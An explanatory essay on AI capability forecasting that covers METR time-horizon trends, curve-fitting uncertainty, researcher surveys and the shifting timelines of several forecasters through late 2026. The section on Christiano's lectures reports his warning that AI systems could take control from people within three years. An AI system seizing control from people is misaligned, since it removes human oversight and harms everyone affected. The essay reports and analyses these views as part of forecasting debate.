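Gregory Lewis, a contractor for the research group Forethought, argued in August 2026 that people describe AI progress as exponential partly because of the measure they plot. No known scale of AI capability has steps that represent equal gains, so a chart's shape depends on the measure used.

His most striking example compares two Claude models. METR put Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at 719 minutes. If capability were proportional to the 50% horizon, the improvement between them would be larger than all the progress in AI before Opus 4.5. Using the 80% horizon, it would be 40% as large as that earlier progress. Hardly anyone who has used both models would say the improvement was that large.

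Lewis also plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed, without taking logarithms. The plot looked nearly the same, with a straight line until about 2024 and a steeper one afterwards. Each extra 6 percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon, so the same models' progress can look linear or exponential depending on the measure. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from the time people need, which may grow exponentially as tasks get harder. A model whose ability rises in equal steps would then complete tasks of exponentially increasing length. Psychological studies give this some support, since they find that people's completion times are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

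One of the people who built METR's task set had already answered a similar objection. The builders chose a wide range of task lengths, but they still had to find out whether the time a task takes people predicts a model's success. It does on METR's tasks, where Kwa and colleagues call it "strongly predictive", but only poorly on some other benchmarks. An exponential may also be natural, because people break a complex task into several simpler ones, then break those down in turn.

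The best reply is that a horizon in hours is meaningful without any theory of capability. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and they can give a model with a 40-hour horizon work that would be hopeless for one with a one-hour horizon. Lewis accepts that time matters in practice and considers economic measures the least bad, though he thinks task length is only very loosely related to economic value.

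The METR contributor also thinks it is loose. On tasks much longer than an agent's horizon, he would not be surprised if doubling the horizon made the work only about 1.2 times as fast. The person would step in half as often, but each time would have to understand about twice as much code and more complicated failures. If that guess held while the horizon grew 50-fold, from 40 hours to a work-year, such work would become 2.8 times as fast.

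Changing the scale used to measure capability does not change the dates. If capability is the logarithm of the horizon, a horizon of one work-year is 5.6 doublings above Astra's instead of 50 times higher, and the trend line reaches it on the same day. But without a natural scale, there is little theoretical reason to expect the line to stay straight, so a forecaster can rely only on its having been straight so far.

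Lewis suspects that part of the 2024 speed-up is an artefact, which could change the estimated doubling time and therefore the dates. METR's single-step tasks separate strong models from weak ones less sharply than its longer tasks do, so steady improvement would have appeared to speed up as models outgrew the short tasks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) might show a speed-up for a similar reason, since benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones. The two measures would then share a flaw, and their agreement would be weaker evidence of a real acceleration.

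METR's original data suggest that this effect is small. On the longer tasks alone, the horizon doubled every 191 days among models released since 2023, compared with 212 days for the whole series. Moving to longer tasks therefore changed the rate by only about a tenth, much too little to explain a fall to 3.6 months. Extrapolating from 40 hours also requires the rate on long tasks, which is what METR now measures.

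### The task length that would amount to a researcher

GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about 40 hours, which METR's David Rein told the AXRP podcast was his rough threshold for concern. Yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed on about two-thirds of the company's four-to-eight-hour tasks. Either Rein's threshold was too low or a 40-hour horizon on the benchmark indicates less capability than he had assumed.

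OpenAI defines its milestones only partly by task length. In September, it announced that it had an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. At the two doubling times in the table, the benchmark horizon would by then be 240 to 1,300 hours, or six weeks to eight months of work, and the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own tasks would be one and a half to seven hours. Nothing in OpenAI's definition indicates that reaching any of these lengths would make an intern a researcher. Whether the system still needs well-defined tasks and human direction probably matters more, since people still set the company's priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue.

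A year in a job is also different from a task that takes a year. Marcus notes that a software engineer may oversee projects that run for months or years, and Lee points out that workplace tasks depend on each other, that goals change, and that people may disagree about whether the result is good. A model could complete a clearly specified 2,000-hour programming task and still be unable to decide what the project needed, so by this reasoning even a work-year is too low a threshold.

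There is an equally good reason to think the 2,000-hour threshold is too high. Hardly anyone does 2,000 hours of work as a single task. METR's contractors had a measured 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, yet people like them hold jobs for years, because they divide the work, ask questions and fix their mistakes. If a lab could divide a project into week-long pieces and check each one with little effort, a reliable one-week horizon might be enough.

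Some research has no human completion time to measure. Lewis asks what the time horizon would be for an average physicist to discover general relativity in 1915. Most physicists would never have done it, however long they worked. A long horizon on tasks that ordinary experts can finish is therefore weak evidence that a model could make such a discovery. Any estimate of the horizon an automated AI researcher would need depends on a guess about how much of AI research is ordinary expert work.

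### Three curves through the same points

All the dates in the first table assume a constant doubling time. An invented example shows how little the early data can do to test that. Suppose researchers measure a new model every four months and get horizons of about 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Three different curves fit these points well:

- **Steady doubling:** h = 2^(t/4), where h is the horizon in hours and t is the time in months.
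- **Shrinking doublings:** each takes 10% less time than the one before, so n doublings take 46.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months.
- **S-shaped growth:** h = 200 / (1 + 199e^(−0.178t)), which starts out almost exponential and levels off at 200 hours.

| Month | Steady doubling | Shrinking doublings | S-shaped growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 4 | 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 4 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
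| 12 | 8 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 24 | 64 | 119 | 53 |
| 36 | 512 | 18,000 | 151 |
| 48 | 4,096 | No finite value | 193 |

For the first 16 months, the curves never differ by more than a fifth. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, so measurements that imprecise could not tell them apart. After that the curves diverge, and the choice of curve affects the dates of distant thresholds more than near ones. The curves reach a work-month after 25 months if doubling times shrink, 30 if they stay constant and 39 if growth is S-shaped. A work-year takes 32 months with shrinking doubling times and 44 with constant ones, and the S-shaped curve never reaches it.

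More data would eventually show which curve fits best, but perhaps too late for the forecast to be useful. Until then, a forecaster has to choose a shape for reasons outside the data. Limits on spending and the rising cost of RL are reasons to choose a curve that flattens. Reasons to choose one that steepens are that AI is doing a growing share of AI research and, some argue, that a system able to manage a month-long project needs little more to manage a longer one. An S-shaped curve also fits almost any history if its ceiling is high enough. With a ceiling of a million hours, it would give nearly the same dates as steady doubling for both thresholds, so knowing that growth must stop someday doesn't help much without some idea of how high the ceiling is.

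A single measurement can easily mislead, as a discussion from August 2025 shows. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported GPT-5's 80% horizon as 25 minutes. A reader replied that this looked like strong evidence against the accelerating curve in *AI 2027*, which reached four hours at the end of 2025, because no model released that year was likely to have eight times GPT-5's horizon. In early 2026, METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at four hours, so the curve was only a few months early at that point. Mythos doesn't establish that doubling times are shrinking, since an unusually large model could have produced a single jump. OpenAI's failed 2018 projection of training compute probably treated such a jump as part of a steady trend.

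### From checkable work to judgement

To turn a benchmark date into a date for real research, a forecaster has to assume how skill on verifiable tasks transfers to work that nobody can check quickly. Newsroom America reports that MIT Technology Review considers this the central question about METR's update. The transfer could be complete but delayed, slower than progress on the benchmark, or absent for some skills.

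If it is complete but late, real work follows the benchmark after a fixed delay. Naam grants that exponential growth closes such gaps quickly, since even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings, or 25 months at METR's latest rate. The real-work dates in the first table depend on this assumption.

The doubling times fitted to OpenAI's success rates for March and October allow a rough test of it. Extending them, instead of METR's rate, gives these dates:

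| Success rate on OpenAI's tasks | Horizon in October 2026 | Doubling time | Work-month | Work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 2¼ hours | 5 months | May 2029 | November 2030 |
| 80% | About 16 minutes | 19 months | Mid-2041 | Early 2047 |

Requiring 80% success on the benchmark causes a delay of 8 to 15 months. Here it delays the work-year horizon by more than sixteen years, because the 80% horizon is much shorter and also seems to grow much more slowly. Of the other changes to the assumptions, only a ceiling on the curve has as large an effect.

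It is also the least certain figure in the calculation, because it depends on an estimated rise of three minutes, from 13 to 16, outside the range of OpenAI's data. If the true values were 12 and 17 minutes, the doubling time would be 14 months and the work-year would arrive in 2041. The row for 50% success is more certain, because its October value falls within the range of tasks OpenAI measured. It starts from a longer horizon than the first table's 16 minutes but doubles more slowly than every 3.6 months, so its dates are within about three months of those the first table gives for OpenAI's tasks under the faster trend.

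Other evidence suggests that benchmark scores overstate how well models do at ordinary professional work. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI is a small research organization that set its own standard, but its tasks are close to the analysis and writing that many office workers do. As with METR's judgement tasks, a single round of tests can't show how quickly models are improving.

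TechRadar adds that OpenAI's agents still struggle to plan experiments and produce reliable results, although they have cut some trials of experimental tools from several days to one. Faster trials could partly make up for weak judgement, because a researcher who can test ten ideas in the time of one needs less skill at choosing among them. This works when each test takes little compute and gives a clear answer, but helps much less when a test requires a large training run. A lab would still depend on people to choose those runs, however long the benchmark horizon became.

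## November and December 2026: what forecasters expect, and how earlier forecasts fared

Nobody can measure the right threshold or the future shape of the curve, so forecasters choose both by judgement. Their record gives some evidence of how good that judgement is. Since 2021, most have underestimated the pace of progress, although several well-known forecasts predicted advances too early.

### Surveys of AI researchers

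Four times since 2016, AI Impacts has asked published researchers when there will be high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), machines that outdo people at every task. Portfolio gives the combined 50% date from each round:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 37 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 |

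The paper on the 2023 round, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gives the 2022 round's date as 2060, a year later than Portfolio does. Either way, the date hardly moved during the six years that brought the transformer, GPT-3 and Chinchilla. It then moved 17 years earlier in 28 months. If researchers had accounted for each advance as it came, their date would have been about as likely to move later as earlier. Two large moves in one direction suggest that they reacted late. But AI Impacts also changed its sample, recruiting from two publication venues in 2022 and six in 2023.

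The wording of the question has affected researchers' forecasts more than eight years of news did. Asked when every occupation could be automated, researchers gave 2164 in 2022, 2116 in 2023 and 2098 in 2024. The gap between this date and the HLMI date narrowed from 104 years in 2022 to 56 in 2024, but 56 years is still about three times as far as the HLMI date has moved since 2016.

Researchers also forecast individual milestones, where errors show up sooner. In 2023 they expected AI to be able to write theorems fit for a top mathematics journal in 22 years. They expected it to be able to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or 2050, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, developed with Claude, settled one of those problems in November 2026.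 He chose some of the directions himself, so the proof isn't a clean test of the forecast. Even so, the researchers seem to have been wrong by more than twenty years about the kind of work that computers can check most easily.

The surveys may also miss the best-informed people. In the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers and about 10% replied. It thinks the sample probably has too few people from frontier labs, which now publish less at the venues it recruits from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns of a bias in the other direction, since people optimistic about a field are more likely to work in it. The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026, and they predate nearly all reasoning models.

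In a smaller, more recent poll, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22% thought AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five. Yet 52% said that AGI required a fundamental discovery, so at least 18% of the respondents must think both that it needs such a discovery and that it exists already or will within five years. With so few respondents, even a random sample would have a margin of error of about ten points.

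### Panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeatedly surveys a panel of experts, and also surveys superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) covers answers from April and May. AGI here means AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

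The much-quoted 2050 date is therefore conditional. An expert with exactly those answers gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), and a 50% chance only some years later. FRI has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to expect an earlier date, but the results can't establish how much earlier, because benchmarks leave out much of what occupations involve.

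On 26 July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, were August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system, which must also complete physical tasks such as assembling a model car. Both forecasts predate METR's autumn reports.

In August 2025, for *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR and FRI asked 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters directly about AI speeding up AI research. The forecasters estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as much as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, three times the earlier pace. The median expert estimate was 20% and the median superforecaster estimate was 8%.

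METR later found that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. This differs from the event the superforecasters were asked about, because it concerns one company, is measured on benchmarks, and uses a comparison period that was already fast. But a doubling within fifteen months of the survey makes their 8% look low. The sample was tiny, and METR calls the results only suggestive.

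### Forecasts that came too late, and some that came too early

Cotra's 2020 report shows how one weak assumption can spoil a careful forecast. Astral Codex Ten finds that she was close on spending and the price of compute, but she assumed that algorithms would improve about 30% a year, and the later estimate is 200%. Over six years, training becomes about 5 times more efficient at 30% a year and 729 times more efficient at 200%, so she was off by a factor of about 150, or about seven doublings of effective compute. She wrote at the time that she had done very little research into that trend.

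Cotra's January forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 became outdated sooner, and by March she had replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours. That may be slightly too high. GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 40 hours in early September, and doubling every 3.6 months from there would give about 85 hours by the end of December.

The AI Futures Project has predicted some developments too early and others too late. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion had already moved to 2028. Other members of the team had later dates, and *Introducing AI 2027* advises readers to treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". The group's later review, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, found that progress had run at roughly 65% to 75% of the predicted pace. Benchmark scores and data-centre construction raised that average,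 while uplift, the help that AI gives to the people building it, had reached only about 17% of what the scenario predicted.

By then Kokotajlo had moved his dates later. "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario," he wrote, in a post that The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* quotes. The group's new model put superintelligence, AI much better than the best people at virtually everything, in 2034. Within months he was moving his dates earlier again:

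| When he gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 for an intelligence explosion |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 for the automated coder |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for the automated coder |
| August 2026 | November 2027 for the automated coder |
| November 2026 | 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher |

The December and April rows come from the AI Futures Project's spring update. In August, Lifland and colleagues judged that actual progress was 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario.

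Kokotajlo has moved his forecast in both directions, which is a better sign than the surveys' one-way drift because it suggests that he responds to evidence whichever way it points. The size of the moves is less reassuring. His median for the automated coder moved two years earlier in eight months, which suggests that the latest date is reliable only to within a few years. He would probably agree that the uncertainty is this wide, since even in August his 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

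Anthropic predicted powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, and that date is now arriving. Redwood Research reads Anthropic's description as requiring AI that can advance AI research without human help and do nearly all the remote scientific work in most fields. OpenAI's agents still fail at about two-thirds of the company's four-to-eight-hour research tasks. Anthropic's date will prove too early unless progress in the next few months is far faster than any so far.

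### The AI Futures update of 10 November

Five days after METR published its Anthropic study, Lifland and colleagues announced that they all expected the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Lifland's median had been about 2030. They read METR's figures as an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7, which would put reality five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on that measure. The same measure had been the furthest behind the scenario in the grading, so either the speed-up jumped in 2026 or at least one of the two estimates is poor.

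They began with simple extrapolations:

| What they extrapolate | What it assumes | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI keeps improving at its recent pace, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Self-reported productivity gains keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's automation levels | The share of research that Claude can lead keeps rising as in Anthropic's chart | Late 2027 |
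| Uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | Each point adds more uplift than the last, and this increase continues in a straight line | December 2027, or July if AI gave no real help a year ago |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Better software alone can keep speeding up progress, without more chips | Some time in 2027 |

The five methods share inputs, so the fact that they give dates within a year of each other is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Labour uplift and one version of the fourth method rely on what lab employees say about their own productivity, which METR considers weak evidence. The automation levels come from ratings by Anthropic's own models. Davidson's model assumes that the feedback loop sustains itself, which is the main point in dispute. The research-taste line depends least on the loop, since it assumes only that the recent pace continues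 and that steady gains on a general index bring steady gains in choosing research directions. METR's tests of judgement showed little sign of the latter.

The group then used its full model, which simulates many possible futures, each with different values for unknowns such as how fast research taste improves. The forecasters kept only the simulated futures in which AI was speeding up progress by about 1.7 times in November 2026. In those futures, the median arrival date for SAR was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of 1.2 times in May 2026, because a rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower growth than in most of the futures they had kept.

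Few of the model's simulated futures matched what happened. Even in Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive of the three, a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November had less than a 4% chance. The group reports this and lists possible faults in the model, but says it could not reach strong conclusions about which of them were responsible.

A forecaster can respond to such a surprise by doubting the measurement or the model. The choice matters a lot, as an invented example shows. Suppose the true speed-up is at least 1.7 in 40 of a model's 1,000 simulated futures, and METR would report such a figure in 60% of those 40 and, by mistake, in 10% of the other 960. METR would then report it correctly in 24 futures and mistakenly in 96. After reading METR's report, someone who fully trusted the model should still think there was only a 20% chance that the speed-up was real.

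Lifland and colleagues trusted METR over their own model, which seems reasonable because METR had data that the model didn't include. But the February 2027 date depends on both, since it starts from METR's number and uses the model to project what follows, even though that number was very unlikely according to the same model. If the model was wrong about how uplift would grow up to November, it may well be wrong about the months afterwards.

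In the median surviving future, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas behind the model the company released that month, and METR's staff found that none of the evaluations AI models designed for them were useful. Neither observation measures taste directly, but both suggest that the forecasting model fits METR's figure by making AI better at research than it was. Overall, the forecasters think a SAR is likely at some point in 2027, rather than simply adopting the February date. They give a 35% to 65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks (TED-AI) before 2028.

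### Christiano's lectures and the replies

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method behind ChatGPT and joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September, gave three public lectures in Toronto from 9 November, speaking for himself. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) says there is a "high risk" that AI systems will take control from people within three years, and that the risk can't be estimated with a quantitative model. A week later, in the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three unless development slows.

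Christiano used to expect advanced AI later. In a previous interview with Patel, before he went to work for the US government in 2024, he gave it a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him as saying that the most obvious way he has been wrong is that "things have moved way faster than I anticipated". He changed his mind in the autumn because of how well AI did at research in mathematics and computer science, and because of METR's report on Anthropic.

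In the lectures, he said that AI systems went from producing acceptable work on under 2% of freelance jobs in a test to around 40% in a year, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). The jobs take a person about ten hours. He argued that machine learning research resembles mathematics and could see a similar surge. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that machine learning is "messier" and depends more on computing power. Those differences are large, because an idea for training a model, unlike a proof, may need a costly run before anyone knows whether it works.

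He changed his view less than the headlines implied. He put the chance of sustained acceleration at 50% two months before the lectures and at about two-thirds by November. That moves the odds from 1:1 to about 2:1, which implies he considered the autumn's evidence about twice as likely with sustained acceleration as without it. Infobae reports that he also called the data low-confidence.

Mowshowitz thinks SAR is somewhat less likely than not to arrive in 2027, but he would be surprised if the labs did nothing to slow down and still had nothing close to a SAR by the end of 2028. He thinks the general move towards earlier dates is right but late, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this pace for months and people should have expected METR to confirm it. He also thinks some people are now overreacting. His criticism that people were late is partly fair, but labs benefit from looking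 fast and their employees' estimates of their own productivity are unreliable, so an outside check had some value even if it mostly agreed with them.

Patel spent a year and a half arguing that models' inability to learn on the job limits their usefulness, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030, as he says in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Three days later he published a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference. Evidence four times as likely if such an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise Erdil's estimate to about 50%.

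Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040. By next year, he expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the main online shop for computer games, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

### The slower views

Naam doubts early dates because of the labs' own data. He estimates that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do today by more than a hundredfold. If that gap stayed the same size, it would delay the scenario by a few years at most, so his case for much later dates depends on the gap growing, and the evidence for that is thin.

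Marcus objects to extrapolating at all. He notes that a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not weigh a trillion pounds by the time it leaves for college. He expects AI to run into limits on energy and chips, or to stall where nobody can formally check the answers. He is surely right that the doubling must end, but that argument alone can't be used to predict when, and AI could pass the thresholds that matter before then.

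In May, Marcus also guessed that Claude Mythos Preview would score under 20%, perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance jobs done online. The score near 40% that Christiano mentions is probably from the same benchmark. Since newer models achieved that score, Marcus may have been right about Mythos. But he took low scores on such work as a reason not to panic yet, and that reason is much weaker six months later.

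Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence (Alliancy, *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*, September 2026). He has long argued that a system has to learn how the physical world works, which is hard to learn from text. Andrej Karpathy has put AGI about a decade away, largely because agents don't keep learning from their work as an employee does (Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*). Both name a specific missing ability, so their views don't depend on how the trend lines are drawn. But models have several times gained an ability by a route critics had not expected, as they did with reasoning in 2024, which weakens these arguments.

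### Disagreements about definitions and about facts

Set side by side, the current forecasts look further apart than some of them are:

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028, same condition |
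| Christiano | Superintelligence | One in three within a year, without a slowdown |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Patel | Superintelligence | Expected by 2030 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert, after an intelligence explosion | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |
| FRI's median expert | AGI that most of the panel recognizes | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

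Erdil's two dates describe different events. AI could be more competent than any expert and still take years to spread through every occupation, or it could automate the economy gradually without any explosion. The 22% of researchers in the Cybernews poll who think AGI already exists also disagree with the others mostly about what the term means, since the poll's definition requires AI to do a wide range of tasks but not all of them.

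The term "recursive self-improvement" causes similar confusion. In *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, distinguishes two kinds. In the weak kind, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself. AI already does this, since it writes much of the labs' code. Someone can accept that and still doubt that progress will keep accelerating with little human involvement.

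FRI and the AI Futures Project really do disagree in forecasting 2050 and 2027. The AI Futures Project gives the much earlier date even though its test is, if anything, harder: TED-AI has to beat top experts, while FRI's AGI only has to beat the 90th percentile. Part of the gap could come from FRI's requirement that most of the panel agree, because agreement may come later than the technology. Another part could come from the experts having answered before the autumn's results. Forecasters who assume no slowdown will also name earlier dates than those who allow for regulation. None of these seems large enough to explain a gap of more than twenty years.

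The remaining dispute is about whether AI that does well on checkable tasks will soon choose research directions well too, and how much that would speed up the field. METR and FRI's pilot survey suggests that the dispute might narrow if AI did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. When the forecasters were told to suppose this, the superforecasters raised their chance of a threefold acceleration from 8% to 18%, close to the experts' 20.5%. METR's benchmark trend could reach a month of work by spring 2027, but nobody has yet published a series of measurements on open-ended projects from which to project a trend.
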